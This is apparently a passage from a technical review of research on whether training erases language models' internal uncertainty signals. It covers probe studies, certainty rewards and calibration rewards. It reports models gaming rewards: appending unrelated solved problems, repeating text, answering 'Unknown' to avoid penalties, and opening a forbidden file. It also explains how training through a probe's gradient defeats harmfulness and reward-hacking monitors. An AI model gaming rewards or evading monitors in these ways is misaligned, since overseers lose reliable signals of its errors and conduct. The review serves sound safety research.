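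The lowest scores are also implausible for a working classifier. DeepMath-Zero was wrong on 65.6% of the questions, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have scored 65.6% instead of 34.4%. For MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, the same guess would have scored 84.5% instead of 15.5%. None of the ten scores beats the best constant guess, and the recovery for DeepMath-Zero is −0.91. Because the probes learned nothing from the backbones, their scores on the reasoning models cannot show that those models lost any information.

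The Qwen3-32B comparison does not involve training at all, because its "backbone" is the same model with reasoning switched off.

Yao and colleagues separately measured the calibration of the models' outputs. They sampled ten answers per question and used the share that agreed as a measure of confidence. The ECE rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-Z1-32B. Agreement among answers is an output signal, so these results are compatible with any of the four outcomes.

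### Reading a probe before a long trace

Even with correct scores, a probe at the end of the question would put reasoning models at a disadvantage. A model without a reasoning trace starts its answer right after the question, but a reasoning model may first write thousands of tokens, and the activations at the end of the question cannot contain the results of that later reasoning.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, measured this effect without changing any weights. They ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings and trained probes on activations from before the response to predict whether a majority vote among five answers would be right. These are the results on mathematics problems:

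| Reasoning setting | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear probe's score fell by 0.14 although the weights stayed the same. If training had lengthened the traces by as much, a researcher could easily have mistaken the drop for lost information. But position does not explain the May 2025 figures, because the scores rose for GLM-Z1-32B and Qwen3-32B, which also reason before they answer.

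The non-linear probe's score of 0.76 suggests that the activations still held most of the information in a form that a linear probe could not read. But the linear probe did better at the high setting when Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted the share of correct answers to problems from the AMC, a US school mathematics competition. The rank correlation between predicted and actual shares was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.11 for the non-linear one. Non-linear probes have more weights to fit, so on a small dataset they can fail even when a simpler probe works.

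### Confident errors after preference training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues found that confident errors, meaning wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, increased 10- to 35-fold after instruction tuning. This measures only output confidence, so a model could make many more such errors and still keep a perfect internal record of which answers are doubtful.

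The paper also traced the increase through Tülu 3, a series of models built on Llama 3.1-8B. The Tülu 3 developers published a version after each stage of training. All versions answered the same factual questions, with answers of about three tokens each. The third column is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers above the 0.95 threshold.

| Last stage of training | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token (nats) |
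|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Every stage made confident answers less reliable. This includes supervised fine-tuning, even though it improved calibration when Xie and colleagues applied it to specific tasks. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper lists 38 confident errors for the same pretrained model.

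Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which token scores highest. In Mistral-7B, the top token was barely ahead until about 85% of the way through the layers, and then its lead grew to more than 4 logits within three layers. The pattern was the same whether a confident answer was right or wrong, and the paper concludes that the activations give no early warning of an error.

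Their own probes contradict that conclusion. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the data, which raised its ECE from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last. They then fitted linear probes to distinguish 2,000 confident right answers from 2,000 confident wrong ones. The balanced set rules out the base-rate problem. The AUROCs at four of the model's 32 layers were:

| Version | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
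|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| After ten passes | 0.735 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.804 |

The refitted probes did about as well after training as before. In a separate test on confident answers, the AUROC of the output's entropy fell from 0.686 to 0.615 with DPO. The logit lens shows which token scores highest, while the probe can use any pattern that separates right from wrong answers, so it can detect an error that the lens misses. Detecting an error also doesn't require the right answer to be encoded in the model. On questions about obscure facts, when Mistral-7B made a confident error, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 42 in the vocabulary.

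Huang and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that stops rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses once the gap reaches a limit. After ten passes, it produced 1,480 confident errors instead of 2,137, a drop of almost a third, but its layer-31 probe scored only slightly higher, at 0.823.

The model before DPO was probably already instruction-tuned. The paper calls it "base", but it also uses that word elsewhere for the instruction-tuned model, and the pretrained Mistral-7B made only 97 confident errors, far fewer than the 2,000 in the test. The probes therefore provide little evidence about the earlier stages of training. The instruction-tuned version also made fewer than 2,000 confident errors, so the test may have used the same answers for every version. If so, the probes measured whether a model could recognize a false answer, which may differ from its doubt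 about its own answer.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

In their test of 580 responses on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues fitted separate probes to Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning. The probes read the activations just before the final answer, so no long trace came between the two. The probes' AUROC was 0.894 before training and 0.929 after. The AUROC for token probability averaged over the response also improved, from 0.752 to 0.865.

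This training rewarded accurate stated confidence as well as correct answers, so it favored keeping an internal record of uncertainty. Sarfati and colleagues warn that their results do not show that training leaves the activations unchanged, partly because some of the problems used to fit the probe were also used in training. The comparison does show that a new probe can still predict correctness very well from a model's activations after reinforcement learning.

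Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, followed a model through training in more detail. They refitted linear probes after every step while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO, which raised the model's accuracy from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probes predicted the difficulty of a problem, not whether the model would solve it. Because the difficulty labels stayed fixed, changes in the model's accuracy could not distort the probes' scores.

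Probes that predicted the difficulty of AMC problems, as rated from students' results, held steady or improved during GRPO training. Probes that predicted the difficulty of grade-school problems, as rated from how often other language models solved them, lost up to half their performance in the early and middle layers. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that GRPO overwrites the second kind of difficulty because it is a noisy signal. But the two sets of probes differ in the problems as well as the source of the ratings, and the result comes from a single training run.

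How hard people find a problem and how often the model solves it are both different from the model's own uncertainty. In the GPT-OSS-20B experiment, probe scores for human difficulty hardly changed with more reasoning (from 0.84 to 0.83), while probe scores for the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Stable information about what people find hard is therefore weak evidence that a model still tracks its own chance of error.

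In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France." For each version, they subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction that works like a probe for truth. The directions from the two versions were very similar, and one taken from the pretrained model still worked in the post-trained one without being refitted.

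Du and colleagues found that a direction for refusing harmful requests did not carry over in the same way. It worked when they moved it from the post-trained model to the pretrained one, but a direction taken from the pretrained model had limited effect on the post-trained one. This may be because models learn facts in pretraining but learn to refuse mostly in post-training. A model's confidence in its own answers could resemble either case, because the model learns a version of it in pretraining, but post-training changes both its answers and when it has reason to doubt them.

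### The evidence for each outcome

The DPO experiment on Mistral-7B is the clearest case of a model keeping uncertainty information without expressing it. Confident errors rose, but the accuracy of the refitted probes held steady. This rules out a large loss of information, but not a change in how the activations represent it, because nobody tested the old probes on the new activations. The evidence for RLVR is indirect and comes from two separate studies. In one, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's output confidence became nearly the same for easy and hard questions under GRPO. In the other, the model's activations still encoded human difficulty ratings.

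Post-training can make an old probe unreliable, as it did for the refusal direction, but the truth direction shows that this doesn't always happen. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) adds weak evidence that internal signals can shift, reporting that attention patterns related to difficulty can change during training, as they did in a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. None of these studies applied a frozen correctness probe throughout RLVR, so how long such a probe stays accurate is unknown.

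The best evidence that training weakens the internal record of uncertainty is the decline in performance of probes that predict how difficult a problem is for other language models. It is still unclear whether a model's information about its own errors weakens in the same way, or whether the lost difficulty information was still available in later layers.

None of the comparisons here shows that training on outputs removes the internal record of uncertainty. Only one, from May 2025, is presented as showing this, and the scores it reports are no better than those from guessing the same value every time.

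A decisive test would be to train two copies of one model, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other also for abstaining when unsure. Researchers would then compare the AUROC of frozen and refitted probes at the end of the question and just before the answer, using both each copy's own answers and a shared set of answers. If the argument that the internal record of uncertainty survives training is right, the copy rewarded for abstaining should keep more of that record.

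## What happens when the signal itself is rewarded

Training for correct answers changes a model's entropy and activations only as a side effect. Some developers reward these signals directly, mainly because they don't need an answer key to do so. Software can compute entropy from probabilities it already has, and running a probe takes little compute. But once developers reward a signal, the earlier evidence that it was trustworthy is out of date.

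### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. Suppose researchers find that low-entropy answers are usually right in a model whose training never directly rewarded low entropy. If further training does reward it, that training favors any change that lowers entropy, including changes that don't improve accuracy. The earlier measurement then no longer shows that a low-entropy answer is likely to be right. The link may survive, but researchers have to measure it again in the newly trained model.

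Training can raise a signal in two ways. A model's average score is

average score = Σ P(response) × score(response)

so training can change either how often the model gives each response or how a given response scores. Suppose a model gives a right answer half the time, with a certainty score of 0.9, and a wrong answer the other half, with a score of 0.3. The average is 0.60. If the model starts giving the right answer 60% of the time, the average rises to 0.66. It also rises to 0.66 if both answers stay equally common but the wrong one's score goes up to 0.42. The reward is the same, but one model has become more accurate and the other only looks surer of its mistake.

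Changing the responses can also go wrong. If some meaningless text scores 0.95, training will favor that text over both answers.

### Certainty as a reward

The simplest certainty reward is low entropy. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained models with this reward and nothing else. For a response of T tokens with token entropies H₁ to H_T,

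entropy reward = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) ÷ T

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty instead. This is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution, in which all tokens are equally probable, and the model's own distribution. For one position and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ ln(V × p)

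and the reward is the average over all positions in the response. Self-certainty is zero when all tokens are equally probable and grows as the unlikely ones become less probable.

Doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 cuts entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 nats and raises self-certainty from 0.31 to 1.04. A reward based on either measure therefore improves, even though the most probable token stays the same and neither formula uses the correct answer.

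Yet both methods made models more accurate at first. Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, and the model's accuracy on a separate set rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training with the correct answers gave 63.6%. On a coding test, which was not part of the training, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with correct answers gave 8.5%. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiments, the entropy reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 11.0% to 27.0% on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Rewarding only correct formatting gave 15.6%, so formatting explains just part of the gain. The model had trained on the same 30 problems, but without seeing the answers.

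### Why accuracy rises at first

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that all such rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences. The paper shows this in detail for a related reward, which gives 1 to each sampled answer that matches the majority and 0 to the rest. If an update reaches its optimum under a KL penalty of strength β, it raises the log-odds of the majority answer by 1/β. Repeated updates then drive that answer's probability toward 1, as long as it remains the majority answer. Real updates stop short of the optimum, so the theory predicts the direction of the change better than its speed.

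Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 75% of questions, and the model gives it with probability 0.7 on each of them. On the other 25%, the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.55 and the right one with probability 0.45. Its sampled answers are then right 64% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.45). If sharpening makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 75%.

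Training uses the information in the model's uncertainty to make it more accurate, and the same change removes the signal. Before training, the probability of the most common answer perfectly separates the questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. After five optimal updates with β = 1, the probabilities for the two groups are 0.997 and 0.995, so an overseer who samples ten answers to a question from either group would almost always see complete agreement.

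Sharpening can help only if the model's preferences are good to begin with. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding low entropy requires that the model already give good solutions a useful amount of probability and that its confidence correlate with correctness on the problems in question.

He, Zuo and colleagues tested how often training corrects a mistake. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for certainty. On 22 problems, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

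In another experiment, He, Zuo and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong, and rewarded agreement with the majority. The sampled answers came to agree almost always, and after 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on every problem, so agreement no longer indicated correctness on those problems. Accuracy on two other sets of competition problems still improved.

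### How certainty rewards fail

With enough training, accuracy falls again. He, Zuo and colleagues compared five rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems and found three patterns of failure:

| Reward | What can raise it without better answers | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty or agreement with the majority | More peaked predictions, or more agreement on a wrong answer | Gradual loss of accuracy |
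| Probability of the whole response | Fewer tokens | Very short answers |
| Average entropy or average log-probability | Predictable extra text | Repetition |

The last two failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token response has a probability of 0.36 and a 200-token response about 0.00004, so rewarding the probability of the whole response favors short ones. A per-token average doesn't penalize length, but it improves when the model adds text that is easy to predict, like the counting sequences that Braun and colleagues inserted into reasoning traces. The easiest text to predict is often a repetition of earlier text. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded low entropy in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself, the model came to produce the same character regardless of the prompt.

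Better settings delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Even with the most stable settings that He, Zuo and colleagues found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable on small datasets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on datasets of 512 or more. Measured by KL divergence, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512.

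In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B for 300 steps with each of three certainty rewards. Accuracy rose sharply during the first pass through the data and later fell, while self-certainty stayed high. The model trained on self-certainty had learned to add new, unrelated questions to its responses. Average reward and average accuracy had almost no correlation over the course of training, so an overseer watching only the reward would miss the failure.

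Even a small reward for certainty can make a model more overconfident when it is added to a reward for correct answers. An entropy penalty, which rewards certainty, had this effect on Jin and colleagues' model at a weight of only 0.001.

### Direct optimization and frozen scorers

Intuitor treats each response's self-certainty as a fixed number when it calculates an update. GRPO compares that number with those of other responses to the same question and makes the responses with higher self-certainty more probable. Zhao and colleagues also tried maximizing self-certainty directly, so each update changed the weights to make the model's predictions more peaked on the text it had already written. Accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed.

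Direct optimization can raise the score of any response, including a wrong one, without changing which response the model chooses. Intuitor's method works through that choice, but it usually raises a response's certainty too, because making a response more probable means making its tokens more probable.

One way to separate them is to calculate self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. The same text then always gets the same score, so the reward can rise only if the text changes. Zhao and colleagues tested this too. After about 100 updates, the model began adding an extra problem, already solved, to each answer. The frozen copy gave this easy extra text a high certainty score, which raised the reward, and accuracy collapsed.

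Zhao and colleagues concluded that a scorer that changes along with the model prevents this kind of exploitation, because their run with one remained stable. But the later 300-step run by Ghimire and colleagues also used a changing scorer, and the model learned nearly the same exploit, so updating the scorer seems to have delayed the problem.

The two groups also disagree about whether self-certainty still separates right answers from wrong ones after Intuitor training. Both used the Mann–Whitney U test, whose statistic can be rescaled to give the AUROC, on 500 mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues found better separation after Intuitor training than after GRPO. Ghimire and colleagues found that training raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and that the scores did not reliably separate them. The length of training might explain the disagreement, because sharpening should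 preserve the order of the scores early on and compress them later.

### Probes as rewards

A developer can also reward a model based on a probe's reading. In a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used probes that detected unwanted behavior to train models to avoid it, then checked whether the probes still worked.

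Their analysis splits the gradient, which is the direction in which an update moves the weights, into two terms. In simplified form,

gradient of average score = E[score × gradient of ln P(response)] + E[gradient of score]

The first term changes which responses the model produces. The second changes the activations that the probe reads, and so changes the score of a given response. Developers choose which terms to use:

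| Method | Terms used | Can the score of a fixed text change? |
|---|---|---|
| Let the gradient flow through the probe's score | Both | Yes, and training pushes it directly |
| Score the current model but treat the score as a constant | First only | Yes, as a side effect of other changes |
| Score the text with a frozen copy of the model | First only | No |

The last column refers to the score used as a reward. Even when a frozen copy of the model computes this score, training changes the trained model's own activations, so a probe that reads them may still become less accurate.

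Fel and colleagues describe five levels of monitoring, each of which allows more of the original probe to change:

| Level | What the overseer uses after training |
|---|---|
| L1 | The original linear probe |
| L2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| L3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer |
| L4 | A probe at a different layer |
| L5 | A different model that reads the input or output |

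L1 is a frozen probe, and L2 and L3 are refitted probes. Success at L5 shows that someone can still detect the behavior, but it doesn't show that the trained model's activations contain the information.

### What happened to the harmfulness probes

The clearest comparison comes from an experiment on harmful answers, in which Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. In models trained without a penalty for harmfulness, linear probes at layer 19 separated harmful answers from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87.

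When gradients flowed through the score, the original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, but a refitted linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than safe ones. Refitted linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than linear ones, and the difference was about the same in models trained without the penalty.

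When the same probe supplied a reward without passing on a gradient, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. The original probe held up about equally well whether the reward came from a frozen copy or from the current model with the score treated as a constant. Freezing the scorer therefore mattered less here than blocking the gradient through the score. To check this, Fel and colleagues took a method that used a frozen copy and added a penalty whose gradient flowed through the trained model's activations. The original probe's AUROC then fell by 0.15 to 0.67 on Mistral and by 0.10 to 0.74 on Llama. Each setting in the harmfulness experiments had only one training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

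The frozen copy also reduced harm more. On a standard set of harmful requests, it cut the average harmfulness score from about 0.70 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the method that let gradients through. But models trained with the frozen copy refused 14–20% of safe requests, compared with 2–10% for the other method. In longer runs, they also produced long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the scorer rated as harmless. As with self-certainty, freezing the scorer prevents training from changing how it rates a given text, but the model can still learn to write bad text that scores well.

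Fel and colleagues found the same pattern in a test of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. After 150 updates with gradients through the score, the original probe's accuracy at detecting the forbidden action had dropped from 98% to 57% (chance is 50%). With the other methods, its accuracy was 87–90%. A refitted linear probe reached 97–98% in every case. These figures are averages over three runs.

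One experiment penalized a model's reliance on the concept of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, but not the concept's presence in the activations. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refitted linear probe still scored perfectly.

### Drift, erasure and nonlinear encoding

Fel and colleagues identify three ways a probe can fail to detect a concept. The concept can drift to another direction in the activations, disappear from the layer, or remain in a form that no linear probe can read.

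Two numbers are enough to show the difference. Let c be 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and let u be some unrelated property, such as whether the question is about science (1) or history (−1). Before training, the activation vector is (c, u), so a probe that reads the first number separates right from wrong perfectly. Training can then rearrange the vectors:

| Answer and topic | Before: (c, u) | Drift: (u, c) | Erasure: (0, u) | Nonlinear: (c × u, u) |
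|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, science | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Right, history | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Wrong, science | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Wrong, history | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| **AUROC, original probe** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **AUROC, refitted linear probe** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **AUROC, nonlinear probe** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

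After drift, a new linear probe can read the second number. After erasure, right and wrong answers have identical vectors, so no probe at this layer can separate them. In the nonlinear case, right and wrong answers have the same average vector, (0, 0), and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one, so a probe that can multiply them separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

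The language models in the study mostly changed in ways that a refitted linear probe could track. Erasure and nonlinear encoding appeared in an image classifier that Fel and colleagues trained to ignore the background of bird photographs. When they removed the linear trace of the background at one layer, the AUROCs of linear probes there fell to 0.44 and 0.59. Those of nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers.

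Refitting a probe to check a finished model is harmless, but refitting it repeatedly during training to keep suppressing the concept may backfire. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues removed the concept's current linear direction at regular intervals. With intervals of 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between removals. With intervals of 10 steps or less, it developed a nonlinear encoding, which it used to perform almost as well as it would have without the removals. A linear probe then found practically no trace of the concept, though a nonlinear probe could recover it almost perfectly.

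### From harmfulness to uncertainty

These results come from probes for harmfulness, sycophancy and reward hacking, so applying them to a correctness probe is an inference. The split into two gradient terms supports it, because the mathematics is the same whatever the probe detects. If developers rewarded high readings on a correctness probe and let gradients pass through it, the original probe would probably fail early too.

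It is less clear whether a refitted probe would recover the information. Training might erase a model's doubt about an obscure date more easily than its sense of what is harmful, because the doubt may not show in the text and may have little use once the model has answered. Readers can often recognize a harmful answer from the text, and a model has to recognize a harmful request in order to refuse it. Refitting also requires labeled answers, which tend to be scarce where developers reward internal signals.

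*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, comes closest to testing this. It used probes to detect hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled claims as supported or not, and the researchers trained a probe to predict these labels. They then trained Gemma 3 12B on questions that call for long factual answers. Whenever the probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes, reading a frozen copy of the original model, scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores formed part of the reward. The original model also judged whether each response was readable and on topic.

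The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The trained model made about as many claims as before (63.4 per answer compared with 63.6), so it had not lowered its rate of false claims by saying less.

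The rewarded probes also kept working on the trained model. Prasad and colleagues sampled 32 retractions or corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose the best. The success rate was about the same whether the probes used the trained model's activations or those of the frozen copy. This suggests that 360 training updates largely preserved the probes' ranking, though the comparison used a single run and tested only the top choices.

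The frozen probes held up much better than the frozen self-certainty scorer, which Zhao and colleagues' model exploited after about 100 updates, possibly because the probes had learned from labeled examples, while self-certainty measures only how predictable a text is. The checks for readability and relevance may also have blocked tricks such as adding an unrelated problem.

The reward also differed from a certainty reward because the probes scored how well the model dealt with a doubtful claim. The model could earn reward by retracting the claim, but not by merely appearing sure of it. Other research has found that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it, and Prasad and colleagues accept that this could happen with their method if training continued longer.

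## Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number and reward it more for an accurate number than for an exaggerated one, so they don't have to rely on signals that are hard to fake. This requires checking the model's answers during training.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a penalty. Suppose a forecaster thinks an answer has probability p of being right. The rule is proper if stating p minimizes the forecaster's expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other number gives a higher expected penalty.

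The Brier penalty is (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on c, and the second is zero only when c = p, so the rule is strictly proper. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.0.

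Other reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between c and z, it would average 0.48 for stating 0.6 and only 0.40 for stating 1.0, so exaggerating would lower the penalty. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is proper, but it has no upper limit, so the penalty for stating 1.0 on a wrong answer is infinite.

### When the model also chooses the answer

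A weather forecaster can't change the weather, but a language model writes the answer whose chances it then estimates. Under the Brier penalty alone, an honest report on a 60% answer costs 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combined the penalty with a reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

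reward = z − (c − z)²

If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

The balance between the two terms matters. With a weight of k on the Brier penalty, an honest model expects

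p − kp(1 − p) = p × (1 − k(1 − p))

At k = 2 and p = 0.4, this is 0.4 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.08. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 gets a reward of exactly 0, which is higher. The same is true whenever the chance of being right is below one half. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. With a logarithmic penalty of weight 1, they calculate that deliberate errors get a higher reward on average for any question where the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

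They tested whether models learn the trick by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions that come with source documents, after removing two documents at random. Questions were harder when the missing documents were relevant. These are the model's accuracies after training:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
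| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some responses were only "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These responses are not really lies, but the user loses answers that would have been right 40% of the time.

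The incentive did not always determine the result. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty drove accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On another, accuracy on hard problems was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% for the correctness reward, although the doubled penalty gave the model an incentive to give up on most of them. Tan, Lin and colleagues do not establish when models learn the exploit. One reward that they prove safe from hacking still trained the model poorly, with 33% accuracy on the easier problems in the first set, compared with 53% for the correctness reward.

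Tan, Lin and colleagues also connect stated confidence to abstention. In a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. They show that any reward safe from hacking is a weighted average of such quizzes over all values of t, apart from fixed bonuses. The model in effect answers every quiz whose t is below its stated confidence. For RLCR, the weight on each quiz is 2(1 − t). To maximize a reward for one stated number, the model must therefore distinguish all levels of confidence, as it would under a varying penalty for wrong answers.

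### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a similar dataset, again with some of the relevant paragraphs missing. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only for correctness, and its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. They also prompted the RLCR model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number, but this explains only part of the improvement. Without the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09, and giving the other model the same instructions lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

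Ranking also improved, but less impressively. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.69 after RLCR and 0.50 after training for correctness. But in the correctness-trained model, which wasn't trained for calibration, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. This involuntary signal ranked the answers at least as well as RLCR's stated confidence, though its ECE was 0.36. On six other datasets, RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities.

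One obstacle to better ranking is that models use very few numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before any confidence training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model tries, and the researchers prove that the training update for each number is at most proportional to that number's current probability. A model that says "0.3" once in a thousand responses is therefore very slow to learn to say it more often.

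Their remedy is to fine-tune the model first on examples spread evenly across the whole range of confidence. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right responses get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2. On eight mathematics benchmarks, this fine-tuning lowered RLCR's average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86.

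### Separating answers from confidence

Ma and colleagues, who documented growing overconfidence under GRPO, argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward makes them conflict. Suppose a model is right half the time and states a confidence of 0.9 after right answers and 0.8 after wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.85, far above its accuracy. If the confidence attached to each answer is fixed, the model can lower its average confidence only by giving the wrong answer more often. More generally, according to their proposition, when a model is overconfident and its confidence is higher for right answers, the gradient that improves accuracy and the gradient that improves calibration have a negative inner product.

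The derivation treats the accuracy that confidence should match as a constant. In the example, raising accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 raises average confidence only to 0.86, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.35 to 0.26 and calibration improves. A model can also change its stated confidence in an answer without changing the answer. The proposition therefore describes a conflict that some updates can cause, and it does not contradict the proof that RLCR's reward is highest for a model that is both accurate and calibrated.

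Their method, DCPO, avoids the conflict by splitting each response in two. The tokens of the reasoning and answer receive a reward for correctness, and the tokens of the stated confidence receive a separate one:

confidence reward = −|c − target|

The target is a weighted average of the response's own result and the share of correct answers in its group. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

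Despite these results, DCPO's confidence reward is not proper. Ma and colleagues' guarantee of calibration assumes a strictly proper rule, but they use the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. In a large group of responses, the target is 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. The average difference is 0.24 if the model states 0.6 and 0.20 if it states 0.8, so the reward favors overstating confidence.

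Later comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether RLCR reduces accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests on mathematics, it was slightly more accurate than training for correctness alone (65.3% versus 64.2%). In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points in both mathematics and code.

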